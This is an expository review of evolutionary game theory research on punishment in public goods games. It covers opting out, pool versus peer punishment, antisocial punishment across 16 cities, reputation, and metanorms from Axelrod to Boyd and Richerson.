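Fowler (2005) first proposed, in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, that letting agents opt out allows punishers to spread. He added punishers and loners, who opt out, to a public goods game and modeled it with the replicator equation. The punishers fined defectors and, more lightly, contributors who did not punish. He proved that only a population made up entirely of punishers could resist invasion by any small group of newcomers, provided that the fine exceeded the cost of contributing and that contributing yielded a higher payoff than staying out.

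Hauert and colleagues object to two of his assumptions. In his model, a single contributor among loners could play the game alone and collect the full benefit, so joining carried no risk. Contributors who did not punish also paid fines when there were no defectors, although nobody could then have known they were unwilling to punish. The second assumption accounted for much of his result, because it gave punishers a permanent advantage over contributors who did not punish and so ruled out drift.

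Without these assumptions, the equations no longer lead to one clear outcome. In the corrected model in *Punishing and Abstaining for Public Goods* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005), the population can end up either as a mix of punishing and non-punishing cooperators or in an endless cycle without punishers. The 2007 model therefore uses a finite population, where random drift decides between punishers and non-punishing cooperators when their payoffs are equal.

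Fowler also concluded that if people can leave, punishers can persist only where following the rule leaves people better off than staying out, so punishment could not enforce just any rule. This limit depends on people being able to leave without penalty. Punishers who fine loners weaken it by making staying out less attractive.

### Paying for punishment in advance

Peer punishers pay nothing until somebody defects, so until then players who contribute but don't punish go unnoticed. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) compared peer punishment with pool punishment. Each pool punisher pays a fee G in advance, as if funding a police force, and each defector then loses an amount B for every pool punisher in its group. In the simulations, G, B, the fine a peer punisher imposes and the cost to the punisher of imposing it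 are all 0.7. Each contribution goes only to the other players, but universal contribution still yields 2 each.

Players must pay the fee beforehand, so everyone can see who hasn't, even if all players contribute to the public good. This lets the fund fine second-order free riders at any time. A plain cooperator among four pool punishers saves the 0.7 fee but loses 2.8 in fines, so cooperators can no longer drift in. The next table shows the leading punishers' share of the time in a population of 100 when mutation is very rare and agents always copy whoever does better.

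| Punishers in the model | Only defectors fined | Second-order free riders also fined |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers | 94% | 94% |
| Pool punishers | 14% | 100% |
| Both kinds | Peer punishers, 95% | Pool punishers, 100% |

If the fund fines only defectors, plain cooperators earn 0.7 more than pool punishers in every round and quickly replace them. If it also fines everyone who does not pay into it, that includes peer punishers. Peer punishers gain nothing from second-order fines, for the same reason as in the 2007 model. Their 94 per cent is higher than the 72 per cent in that model mainly because of the copying rule. When agents always copy whoever earns more, defectors and loners are replaced much faster, but drift among strategies with equal earnings is no faster.

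When deterrence works and nobody defects, each agent earns 2 in a population of peer punishers but 1.3 in a population of pool punishers, because the pool's fee is still due. With one defector in a group, a punisher loses 0.7 under either system, and with two or more, a punisher loses less under the pool. Agents still do better with the pool than without any punishers, when this game yields an average of 1 in the long run. But if mutation is rare, no other type can invade a population of pool punishers, so the population keeps using the pool and earns about a third less than peer punishers would.

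Sigmund and colleagues found that when nobody fined second-order free riders, a mutation rate of around 0.01 was enough to destroy cooperation, and loners took over. Pool punishers who did fine them withstood much higher rates. When participation was compulsory, defectors won against either kind of punisher. The model leaves out antisocial punishment, so neither loners nor funds set up by defectors can fine cooperators.

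### Where the escape route is missing

Opting out only helps if the people who leave can be kept from the benefits. Hauert and colleagues give the climate as an example of a public good that nobody can opt out of, and their model predicts widespread defection there. Staying out must also leave people better off than defecting among defectors. That holds if a failed hunt wastes a day's work, but not if defectors can tend their own gardens and then ask for a share of the meat. Finally, each contributor must benefit as much in a group of two as in a group of five, since otherwise the first few cooperators could not do better than loners. Sharing food to guard against a bad day can meet this condition, but an irrigation canal does not, because two people cannot build one.

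Hauert and colleagues cite an experiment in which players chose between a public goods game with punishment and one without. Players came to prefer the game with punishment, though most needed a few rounds to overcome their reservations. This suggests that people will accept punishment voluntarily, but the players did not have the option of staying out of both games.

Shin, Vallury and colleagues (2022), in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection on the evolution of altruistic punishment*, added loners, agents who opt out, to the 2003 simulation of 128 competing groups. They kept its parameters, tried groups of 20 to 120 agents and loner payoffs from 0.80 to 1.30, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. In groups of 80 or more, opting out raised cooperation when the loner payoff was between 0.8 and 1.0, with the best result at 0.95. At 1.05, cooperation dropped sharply.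 In groups of 60 or fewer, opting out did not raise cooperation at any payoff and tended to reduce it.

These results are compatible with the 2007 model, whose cycle disappears here because the payoffs differ in two ways. First, agents have a baseline payoff of 1, so defectors in a group without contributors earn 1, more than a loner's 0.95, and loners do not replace them. Second, the benefit of the public good depends on the share of contributors in the whole group, including loners, so a few contributors among loners earn barely more than 0.8. At a loner payoff of 1.05, loners do replace unpunished defectors, but contributors earn more than loners only when they make up more than half the group, so a group of loners tends to remain one.

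Opting out can still help at lower payoffs because defectors leave when punishment has cut their earnings enough. If 30 per cent of a group are punishers and the rest defect, a defector earns 0.91, so it does better to leave for a loner payoff of 0.95. The remaining punishers then have fewer defectors to fine. But punishers can leave too, which makes defecting safer. Shin and colleagues suggest that the first effect outweighs the second in large groups because behaviour spreads through them more slowly, so groups stay different for longer and competition between them has more variation to act on. They did not test this explanation separately.

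### Loners who help or harm the rest

In all these models, loners have no effect on the public good, which is often unrealistic. A patient who pays for private treatment shortens the queue at the public hospital, while a lead developer who leaves an open-source project may seriously damage it. In *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) let each loner increase or reduce the pot by some amount. The participants share the gain or loss, and the other payoffs follow the 2007 model.

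Suppose each loner adds 1 to the pot. In a group of five with two participants, the three loners add 3, or 1.5 per participant. The gain per participant falls to 0.67 with three participants, 0.25 with four, and zero with five. The average over these four cases is about 0.6, which explains most of what Song and colleagues found. At a loner payoff of 1, punishers normally need a multiplier r of at least 2 to hold the population most of the time. Helpful loners raise the payoff from taking part by about 0.6, which lowers the required r to about 1.4. Loners who each take 1 from the pot raise the required r to about 3.

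When loners add to the pot, defectors benefit too, so staying out beats defecting only if the loner payoff exceeds about 0.6. With r = 3 and a loner payoff of 0.5, punishers hold the population 86 per cent of the time if loners have no effect on the pot. If each loner adds 1, defectors hold it 100 per cent of the time, because loners can no longer displace them and the cycle stops. If the loner payoff is then raised to 1, the cycle continues and punishers hold the population 88 per cent of the time.

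Harmful loners cause a different failure. With r = 3 and a loner payoff of 1, the population consists of loners 85 per cent of the time and punishers only 13 per cent, because the loners harm anyone who tries to start the game. If the loner payoff is only 0.5, punishers prevail again. They can prevail even when it is moderately negative, because harmful loners push the defectors' payoff below zero, so leaving is still better than defecting. But this is an exception. When Song and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of parameters, punishers were almost absent in the vast majority of cases where the loner payoff was negative.

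## When cooperators are the ones punished

Of the models described so far, only Salahshour's lets defectors or loners fine an agent for contributing. People do this in experiments, and economists call it antisocial punishment. In several simulations, allowing it eliminates most or all of the cooperation that punishment had seemed to produce.

### The evidence from 16 cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, documented the punishment of cooperators in 16 cities around the world. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the researchers recruited middle- and upper-class university students so that the groups would be comparable. The students played a public goods game in anonymous groups of four for ten rounds, and each received 20 tokens per round. Most played the game twice, once with a punishment stage and once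 without. Each token a player spent on punishment took three tokens from the target. Players saw what the others had contributed but never learned who had punished them.

Herrmann and colleagues found that students in some cities punished only low contributors, while students in others punished high contributors just as much, which sometimes cancelled the rise in cooperation that punishment otherwise produced. *Anti-social Punishment*, an online summary of the study, lists seven cities where introducing punishment had no effect on contributions: Minsk, Samara, Dnipropetrovsk, Muscat, Istanbul, Riyadh and Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak, although this correlation doesn't show which causes which.

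Some of these students may have been taking revenge for fines they had already received. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, checked this by looking at only the first round, before anyone had been fined. They counted punishment as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. In Nottingham, the odds that a student would punish a lower contributor were about 160 times the odds that they would punish anyone else. In five cities (Riyadh, Dnipropetrovsk, Samara, Minsk and Muscat), the difference was not statistically significant. Rand and Nowak conclude that the two kinds of punishment were equally common there, which slightly overstates the result. The odds were still 1.6 to 1.9 times higher for lower contributors in Riyadh, Dnipropetrovsk and Samara, though they were lower for them in Minsk and Muscat.

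Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, report how the students responded to fines. Without punishment, nearly 80 per cent contributed the same amount in the next round. After a fine from someone who had contributed more, only 20 per cent did, and most of the others contributed more than before. After an antisocial fine, nearly 40 per cent stayed at the same amount, and the rest moved up or down with no clear tendency. Antisocial punishment therefore seems to unsettle contributions more than it lowers them. (Low contributors have little room to go down, which makes ordinary punishment look somewhat more effective than it is.)

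The motives for antisocial punishment also vary more than the name suggests. Bryson and colleagues note that the lowest contributor in a group sometimes punished the second lowest, apparently to make them contribute more. *The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment* reports that punishing cooperators can even help cooperation when the punishers cooperate conditionally and their targets unconditionally. This fits the earlier models, in which plain cooperators undermine punishment.

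### Letting anyone punish anyone

Most modellers left antisocial punishment out because it seemed to make no sense. It costs the punisher money and may discourage contributions that benefit the punisher. Rand and Nowak note that standard economic theories of social preferences also predict it should not occur. But leaving it out biases a model towards cooperation. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that two of the four strategies in Hauert and colleagues' 2007 model contribute, while only one defects. Even if payoffs had no effect, that population would contain twice as many contributors as defectors.

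Rand and Nowak kept the 2007 game but gave its agents every possible punishment strategy. An agent contributes, defects or stays out as a loner, and it decides separately whether to punish each of the three groups, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. Loners can also punish others.

They drew 100,000 random sets of payoffs for a population of 100 and groups of five. The multiplier r was between 1 and 5, the cost γ of punishing was between 0 and 5, and the fine β was between one and five times that cost. For each set, they calculated how much time the population would spend in each state in the long run if mutations were very rare. The table shows the averages as percentages.

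| | No punishment | Only cooperators punish, and only defectors | Anyone punishes anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing | 34 | 87 | 34 |
| Defecting | 18 | 6 | 30 |
| Staying out | 48 | 8 | 37 |

With the full set of strategies, punishment does not increase cooperation, and contributors make up less than half the population in more than 98 per cent of the draws. Defectors are more common than without punishment, and they mostly replace loners. Agents also lose payoff by punishing and being punished, so the population is worse off than if nobody could punish.

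### Why punishment protects whoever is established

Cooperators who punish can stop the loner cycle by fining the defectors who would otherwise replace them. But defectors can protect themselves in the same way by fining loners, and loners by fining cooperators.

With the values of the 2007 example (r = 3, σ = 1, β = 1, γ = 0.3), a single cooperator among 99 loners earns 1 without punishment, as they do, and may spread. If the loners punish cooperators, the four in its group fine it a total of 4, leaving it with −3. Each loner has only a 4 in 99 chance of being in that group, so punishing lowers its average payoff by about 0.01. A single loner among defectors who punish loners also ends with −3, although without punishment it would earn 1 more than they do.

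None of these regimes lasts forever, because each has second-order free riders. When there are no cooperators to fine, loners who punish cooperators earn the same as loners who don't, so the punishers can disappear by drift, and the next cooperator to appear can then take over. The punishing cooperators of the 2007 model lose their dominance in the same way. When every regime can protect itself through punishment but lose its punishers to drift, cooperation has no special advantage.

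In the results, agents almost never punish their own kind, and the three main punishing strategies are about equally common. Cooperators who punish only defectors dominate the population 21 per cent of the time, defectors who punish only loners 20 per cent, and loners who punish only cooperators 22 per cent. About four-fifths of the agents willing to punish cooperators are loners. Defectors gain little from punishing cooperators in this model, because cooperators would not replace them anyway.

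Stronger punishment does not raise cooperation, which is high only when the multiplier is large and fines are too small to matter much. Among the draws in which cooperation exceeded 65 per cent, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all draws. When fines are heavy, all three regimes are well protected and the population moves between them mainly by drift, so it spends a similar share of the time in each.

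If agents cannot opt out and the full set of strategies is available, cooperation never does better than defection, and defectors who punish cooperators are always the most common type. Rand and Nowak acknowledge that this version cannot explain why many people contribute in compulsory experiments. They suggest that people bring habits into the laboratory that evolved in situations they could leave.

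They tested this idea with two small experiments on people recruited online. In one, 73 people played a game they could leave for a fixed 50 cents, and then a compulsory game with new partners. Those who had opted out of the first game contributed about 20 of their 40 cents in the second, compared with 31 cents for the others. In the other, with 196 people, those who had opted out spent nearly twice as much punishing people who contributed at least as much as they did. Both results agree with the model's predictions, but these punishers were playing the compulsory game themselves, so the experiments do not show that people who stay out of a joint project punish those who take part, as the model's loners do.

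### When mutation is frequent

The result does not depend on mutation being rare. In simulations at mutation rates of 0.001 and 0.01, Rand and Nowak again found average cooperation of 33 to 34 per cent. At much higher rates, Traulsen and colleagues had found that punishment could sustain cooperation even in a compulsory game. In *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, Hauser, Nowak and Rand repeated the high-mutation analysis with antisocial punishment included.

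When mutation keeps all strategies equally common, their result follows from simple arithmetic. A compulsory game has eight strategies, of which half punish cooperators and half punish defectors. A cooperator or a defector is therefore punished by about two of its four co-players and loses about 2 in fines. Because the fines are equal, defectors keep the 0.4 advantage they have without punishment. With only the three strategies of the earlier model, a third of the population fines defectors and nobody fines cooperators, so a defector loses 1.33 and falls behind. Hauser and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern over a wide range of mutation rates.

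### If loners cannot punish

The role of loners is the most questionable part of Rand and Nowak's model. Someone who avoids the public goods game may not want to spend money on punishing strangers for playing it. *Leaving the loners alone* (García and Traulsen, 2012) examines the case where loners neither punish nor are punished. That leaves nine strategies: four that contribute, four that defect, and one that stays out.

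Cooperation then recovers, even though defectors can still fine cooperators. In their 2025 comparison, García and Traulsen find that when selection is strong, the nine strategies produce the same level of cooperation as the original four, while the 24 strategies do not. This is because defectors can no longer fine the loners who replace them in the cycle, and loners can no longer fine the cooperators who replace them in turn. Only cooperators can still fine the type that would replace them. The fines that defectors impose on cooperators do not stop loners from replacing defectors.

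The right version depends on the situation a model is meant to represent. García and Traulsen give the example of a group hunt, where people who stay at home cannot see who did their share and so cannot punish anyone for it. But a household that declines to join a street clean-up can see who is sweeping. The hunters could still punish those who stayed at home, and punishment of this kind reduced contributions in the 2007 model.

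The recovery also requires mutation to be rare. Hauser and colleagues tried the nine strategies at higher mutation rates and found that cooperation was again at a disadvantage. In the extreme case, cooperators do worse with punishment than without it. Contributors and defectors pay the same fines and fees on average, while loners pay neither, so punishment mainly benefits loners.

### Competing groups

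Fights between groups and fixed neighbours, which both helped punishers in the earlier models, have had mixed results against antisocial punishment. Hauser and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Rand and three co-authors in which agents on a lattice played a two-person version of the dilemma. When defectors could punish cooperators, rare cooperators could no longer invade a population of defectors.

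Bryson and colleagues describe a 2012 model by Powers, Taylor and Bryson of competition between groups. Agents play a public goods game with punishment once per generation, and those with higher payoffs leave more offspring. Groups stay together for a fixed number of generations. Then everyone joins a common pool, from which new groups form at random. Groups that have grown larger contribute more members to the pool, so groups compete without fighting.

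When only defectors could be punished, cooperation usually evolved if groups started small and stayed together for many generations. These conditions make groups differ more from one another, which strengthens competition between them. Adding defectors who punished cooperators narrowed the range of group sizes and durations at which cooperation evolved. These antisocial punishers never took over as long as punishing reduced their own fitness, but they could still prevent cooperation. A modeller who left them out because they were rare would therefore overestimate the range of conditions under which cooperation evolves.

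In these models, antisocial punishers won only when agents could gain from punishing. In one example, groups started with 15 members, and each punishment added 0.1 to the punisher's payoff instead of reducing it. Antisocial punishers took over when groups reformed every generation, but punishers of defectors won when groups stayed together for 30 generations. Neither kind of punishment is altruistic here, since the punisher gains in both cases.

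### Bryson's in-group hypothesis

Bryson and colleagues suggest that people who punish cooperators gain social status. Punishment is an act of aggression, and others may avoid conflict with someone known to be aggressive. People who depend mainly on their standing within a group may therefore benefit from punishing its generous members, while those who depend on how well the whole group does should hold back. The hypothesis is that people punish cooperators less when they see them as members of a trusted in-group, and that societies differ in how readily people extend this trust to strangers.

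Their main evidence comes from the 16 cities. They counted the students who contributed all 20 tokens in the first round of a game without punishment, and those who contributed nothing. The share of full contributors varied much more between cities than the share of free riders. Cities with more antisocial punishment also had a smaller share of full contributors (a correlation of −0.62), but no significantly different share of free riders. Having a full contributor in the group also reduced antisocial punishment, possibly because other players took the generosity as a sign of belonging.

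Bryson and colleagues also cite a study of the Pahari Korwa, a small minority population in India. Antisocial punishment was lower in villages they shared with other peoples than in villages where they lived by themselves. Having an obvious out-group nearby may have led them to treat one another as an in-group.

The hypothesis fits these findings but does not follow from the simulations, because the modellers built the benefit of punishing into their models. The students in the experiments were also anonymous and never learned who had punished them, so they could not have gained any status in the laboratory. For the hypothesis to hold, they would have to be acting on a habit that benefits them elsewhere, which is similar to Rand and Nowak's explanation. The causation behind the correlation could also run the other way, if people who are used to antisocial punishment have learned not to be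 conspicuously generous.

### Antisocial punishers have free riders too

In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) returned to the lattice and reached a more hopeful result. Their agents play in the same overlapping groups of five as in Helbing and colleagues' model. Each agent is a plain cooperator, a plain defector, a cooperator who punishes defectors, or a defector who punishes cooperators. Both kinds of punishment have the same cost and effect, and nobody can opt out of the game.

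At r = 3.8, cooperators can survive on the lattice without punishment because they form clusters, and antisocial punishers almost always die out. At r = 3, clustering is not enough. If the population contains only punishing cooperators and punishing defectors, the defectors win whatever the fine and the cost. But when plain defectors are also present, punishing cooperators can take over the entire lattice.

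The plain defectors make this possible because they are second-order free riders on antisocial punishment. Suppose a player loses 0.8 in fines if all four co-players punish it, and 0.36 if it punishes all four of them. In a group with two punishing cooperators, each defector then loses 0.4 in fines. A defector who punishes both cooperators loses another 0.18, so a plain defector does better. Where there are no cooperators, antisocial punishers have nobody to fine, and the two kinds of defector earn the same.

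A cluster of punishing cooperators can therefore survive if it starts inside a patch of plain defectors. The plain defectors form a thin layer around the cluster. This layer advances outward into the territory of the antisocial punishers, while the punishing cooperators advance into the layer from the inside. Once the antisocial punishers are gone, the cooperators eliminate the last plain defectors. Szolnoki and Perc demonstrated this by placing two clusters on a lattice, a large one without the protective layer and a small one with it. The large cluster shrank, and the small one grew until it filled the lattice.

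A higher cost of punishing can help cooperators here, because it gives plain defectors a greater advantage over antisocial punishers. When the cost is very low, the layer of defectors advances too slowly and the antisocial punishers may win. At somewhat higher costs, the three types can keep replacing one another across the lattice indefinitely. If the cost is too high relative to the fine, all cooperators die out early.

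Szolnoki and Perc think the 2010 lattice study reached a different result because its lattice was too small. In their example, with 640,000 agents, cooperators nearly disappeared before a single surviving cluster began to grow. On a small lattice, the cooperators would probably have died out by chance. This is a good reason to distrust small lattices as a guide to very large populations, but less of a reason to dismiss them as models of small communities, where chance extinction is a real possibility. The mechanism also depends on lasting local ties, and Szolnoki and Perc find that it does not work in a well-mixed population.

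### Adding reputation

Reputation can have some of the same effect in a well-mixed population. *Reputation and punishment sustain cooperation in the optional public goods game* (Podder, Righi and Pancotto, 2021) starts from Rand and Nowak's 24 strategies and gives every agent a public reputation based on its last move. Contributing always earns a good reputation (1). Defecting and staying out earn either 0 or −1, depending on the social norm. Agents can base their next move on the average reputation of their co-players, for example by contributing when it is good and otherwise staying out. This raises the number of strategies to 88.

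Their simulations used 1,000 agents in groups of five, which played an average of about 11 games together before being reshuffled. The multiplier was 3, the loner payoff 1, the cost of punishing 1 and the fine 2. Without reputation or punishment, agents contributed about 20 per cent of the time. Allowing all kinds of punishment lowered that rate further. Reputation without punishment raised the rate to about 40 per cent, but only under a norm that gave defectors a worse reputation than loners. With both reputation and punishment, contributing became the most common move under this norm, and loners became marginal.

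Antisocial punishment is much less effective when agents cooperate conditionally, because conditional cooperators are harder to target. An agent that contributes only when others are likely to cooperate will opt out among loners, so loners who punish cooperators have no reason to punish it. Very few antisocial punishers survived. Punishment of defectors also became rare. At least three-quarters of the agents using each of the leading strategies punished nobody, since the threat of a bad reputation already discouraged defection at no cost to anyone.

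If the norm gives loners a worse reputation than defectors, cooperation collapses with or without punishment, and most agents stay out. For cooperation to last, loners need a good enough reputation that cooperators can stay out to avoid defectors.

Two features of the model favour this result. Podder and colleagues used a mutation rate of 0.1, and cooperation declined at lower rates because it relied on mutation to keep supplying punishers. They also left out strategies that defect or stay out in good company and contribute in bad company, which they considered counterintuitive. Of the 11 remaining strategies, five contribute in good company, three defect and three stay out, so frequent mutation favours cooperators. Leaving out strategies that seemed pointless also made the earlier models of punishment look so successful, though it may matter less here.

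### Hidden and visible punishment funds

Antisocial punishers can also pool their punishment. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) adds a fund for punishing cooperators to the pool-punishment model of Sigmund and colleagues. An agent can support this fund, the one against defectors, both or neither, and one supporter is enough to set up a fund. Each supporter pays γ = 0.7 and takes β = 1.5 from every agent the fund targets. The other parameters have their usual values (r = 3, c = 1, σ = 1 and groups of five), but each contribution goes only to the other four members. Loners neither punish nor pay fines.

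If the funds are hidden, agents must decide whether to contribute without knowing which funds exist. In simulations of this case with 50 agents, cooperation was about 6 percentage points lower than in the same model without antisocial funds, while defection was 4 points higher and staying out was 2 points higher. The loss of cooperation is much smaller than in Rand and Nowak's model, as one would expect when loners cannot punish.

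An antisocial fund helps defectors by fining cooperators. In a population of plain cooperators, a plain defector earns 1 more than they do because it keeps its contribution. A defector who supports an antisocial fund pays 0.7 for it, so its lead starts at only 0.3. But each supporter in a cooperator's group takes 1.5 from the cooperator, so the lead grows as supporters spread. Once they exceed about 12 per cent of the population, their lead is larger than the 1 a plain defector would have without the fund, and the cooperators disappear faster. The fund then has nobody left to fine, and plain defectors or loners replace its supporters. The antisocial fund never becomes common for long, but having it as an option lowers cooperation.

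If the funds are visible, agents can see which exist before deciding whether to contribute. An agent makes this decision for each of four situations (no fund, only the fund against defectors, only the fund against cooperators, or both), which allows 16 combinations. Multiplied by the four choices about which funds to support, this gives 64 strategies, plus the loner. García and Traulsen simulated all 65 and found that the population spent the vast majority of its time as a mixture of two kinds of agent. Supporters pay for the fund against defectors and contribute when it exists. Opportunists never pay for a fund, but they contribute if the fund against defectors exists and defect if there is no fund.

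The proportions of this mixture follow from the payoffs. Let x be the share of opportunists and n the group size.

- A supporter always has a fund in its group, because it can set one up by itself. Everyone in the group then contributes, so it earns rc − c − γ = 3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3.
- An opportunist has a fund in its group unless all n − 1 of its co-players are opportunists too, which happens with probability x^(n−1). With a fund, it earns rc − c = 2. Without one, nobody contributes and it earns 0. Its average payoff is therefore (rc − c)(1 − x^(n−1)), or 2(1 − x⁴) in groups of five.

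The two earn the same when x^(n−1) = γ/(rc − c), which gives

x* = (γ/(rc − c))^(1/(n−1)) = (0.7/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.77.

About 77 per cent of the population are then opportunists and 23 per cent supporters. A group of five has no fund only if all five members are opportunists, which happens with probability 0.77⁵ ≈ 0.27. The other 73 per cent of groups have a fund, and everyone in them contributes. The simulations with 50 agents gave the same figures.

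The mixture is stable because opportunists earn less as they become more common. If they rise to 90 per cent, more groups lack a fund, and an opportunist's average payoff falls to about 0.69, well below the supporters' 1.3. If they fall to 50 per cent, they earn about 1.88 and spread again. Supporters therefore survive alongside second-order free riders, who eliminated them in many earlier models.

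Antisocial funds cannot spread in this mixture. An agent who pays for one and defects still receives a fine of 1.5 from the fund against defectors, so it earns at most 3 − 0.7 − 1.5 = 0.8, less than the 1.3 that the others average. An agent who defects despite a visible fund earns at most 1.5 in that group, compared with 2 for an opportunist. An agent who contributes even without a fund benefits opportunists who contribute nothing in return. Cooperation no longer requires the option to stay out, as it did in the earlier models, because a population of defectors can drift towards agents who would contribute if a fund appeared.

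Supporting the fund is not altruistic in this mixture, because a supporter surrounded by opportunists gives up 0.7 and earns 2 that it would not otherwise have had. García and Traulsen compare the situation to a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants a job done but would prefer that somebody else do it. Everyone earns 1.3 on average, the same as if all of them paid for the fund, because the opportunists' savings on fees are offset by losses in groups where nobody contributes.

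By the same formula, 67 per cent of groups of 20 would have a fund if only about 5 per cent of people were supporters. This depends on the generous assumption that one person paying 0.7 can deter 19 others. When García and Traulsen required at least two supporters for a fund in groups of five, the share of supporters rose to about 43 per cent, and the share of groups with a fund fell only slightly, to 72 per cent. They also assume that everyone can see whether a fund exists and that any fund works as intended. A corrupt fund, or one that merely looked active, might not keep the opportunists contributing.

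## How punishment can hold a harmful rule in place

One way to deal with second-order free riders is to punish them too, as Salahshour's fund did. Theorists use the term "metanorm" for a rule that punishes people for failing to punish. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) gives the example of honour codes under which a student who fails to report a cheat is also guilty, and so is anyone who tolerates that failure. But an agent that punishes for fear of being punished has the same reason to punish whether the rule it enforces is useful, pointless or harmful.

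### Axelrod's two games

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated metanorms in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). His population has 20 agents, each with two inherited traits. Boldness is the agent's willingness to defect at the risk of being seen, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. Each trait takes one of eight values between 0 and 1, which the program assigns at random at the start.

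In the norms game, every agent gets one chance to defect in each round. The program draws a probability S, anywhere between 0 and 1, that any given other agent will see the defection. The agent knows S and defects if its boldness is higher. The payoffs are:

- a defector gains 3, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1
- an agent that punishes a defection pays 2 and takes 9 from the defector

After four rounds the agents reproduce. Those with a payoff at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The program stores each trait as three binary digits and flips each digit with a probability of 0.01 when it copies an agent.

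The metanorms game adds another kind of punishment. If an agent sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the remaining 18 agents notices this with probability S, as before, and may punish that agent. This again lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the punished agent's by 9. A single trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment.

Axelrod ran each game five times for 100 generations. The norms game ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm against defecting would collapse in the long run, leaving agents bold and unwilling to punish. In the metanorms game, all five runs ended with very low boldness and high vengefulness. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

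### What a million generations changed

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's norms and metanorms games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations, far more than Axelrod could have computed in 1986. They confirmed his result for the norms game. In the metanorms game, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as he had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run. The starting conditions did not affect the long-run outcome, because mutation can turn any population into any other. *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that without mutation, a population in which everyone follows the same strategy would stay that way forever, so the starting conditions would matter.

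The norm collapses partly because it deters defection so well. When everyone is fully vengeful, the most successful level of boldness is 4/169, so agents defect only if the chance of being seen is below about 2.4 per cent. An agent that sees one of these defections is therefore unlikely to be caught letting it pass. By Axelrod's payoffs, it saves 2 by not punishing but can expect to lose about 2.6 to the agents who might notice. If boldness falls by half, the expected loss drops to 1.3, and letting defections pass becomes the better choice. Vengefulness then declines, which makes it even safer not to punish and eventually makes it safe to defect.

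While nobody defects, vengefulness drifts at random, so few agents may be willing to punish a bold agent by the time one appears. Drift had a similar effect in the model of Hauert and colleagues.

Galan and Izquierdo then changed the settings one at a time, with 1,000 runs of up to 200,000 generations for each change.

| Change | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut from 0.01 to 0.001 | Collapsed much sooner, and the collapse was more lasting |
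| Cost and fine for punishing non-punishers cut to a tenth | Collapsed quickly and stayed that way |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Held in almost all runs |
| Agents reproduce by winning random pairwise contests | Collapsed quickly, almost for good |

Rarer mutation gives vengefulness more time to drift between defections, and random contests widen the drift. Smaller fines for non-punishers are arguably more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting but rarely at those who don't grumble. Axelrod's original values were extreme, because in a single round an agent could gain 3 by defecting and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. With the fine cut to a tenth, an agent that lets a defection pass in a fully vengeful population saves 2 and loses only about 0.26.

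A larger gain from defecting raises the most successful boldness to 11/169, or 6.5 per cent, so defections become easier to see, and so do agents that ignore them. An agent that lets a defection pass still saves 2 but now loses about 7. A norm may thus be easier to maintain when people have more reason to break it. Defectors similarly helped punishers in the lattice model of Helbing and colleagues.

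Even this success depends on a single trait controlling both kinds of punishment. Galan and Izquierdo expect the norm to fail in the long run if the two can evolve separately, because agents could then obey the norm while avoiding the losses that come from enforcing it.

### Where the content of the rule drops out

In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson considered agents that follow a rule, punish those who break it, punish those who fail to punish rule-breakers, and so on. Once such agents are common, they can keep any costly behaviour in place, whether or not it benefits the group.

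The reason is easy to see in the payoffs of a later model, by Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*. Following the rule costs an agent c. If everyone follows it, each member of the group receives b. A share p of the members follow the rule and a share q punish violations. Each punisher takes β from each violator, and the group has N members. Leaving out mistakes:

- a follower earns bp − c
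- a violator earns bp − Nqβ
- the follower's advantage is Nqβ − c

Only the term bp contains the rule's effect on the group, and it cancels because followers and violators receive it equally. The rule's survival therefore depends only on whether the fines exceed what followers lose by obeying.

Suppose that obeying costs 4 and that a violator faces fines of 20. Under a good rule with b = 10, a follower earns 6 and a violator −10. Under a bad rule with b = −10, a follower earns −14 and a violator −30. Obeying is better by 16 in both cases, although under the bad rule everyone would be 14 better off if they all gave it up. (The equation ignores the violator's effect on its own share, b/N. In a group of 20 that is 0.5, far too little to change the result.)

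The term b also cancels out of the decision whether to punish, because an agent compares only the cost of punishing with the fines for not punishing. LessWrong's *Punishing Non-Punishers* recounts an extreme case devised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A country has a rule that everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and another that all citizens must kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks out against one or fails to enforce one. The second rule also applies to itself, so anyone who fails to kill a rule-breaker must be killed too, as must anyone who fails to carry out that killing, and so on. No citizen can safely be the first to stop, even though every citizen may hate the system.

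### Conformity instead of an endless chain

Henrich and Boyd doubt that real chains of punishment go on for long. Few people punish others for failing to punish non-punishers. But if the chain ends, the punishers at its last stage can stop without being punished, and the free-rider problem returns there.

Their solution is to let agents copy common behaviour as well as successful behaviour. A parameter α sets the weight of conformity, from 0, where agents copy only success, to 1, where they copy only the majority. Without punishment, conformity could sustain a rule that lowers its followers' payoffs only if α exceeded one half, and at that level no new behaviour could spread, however useful.

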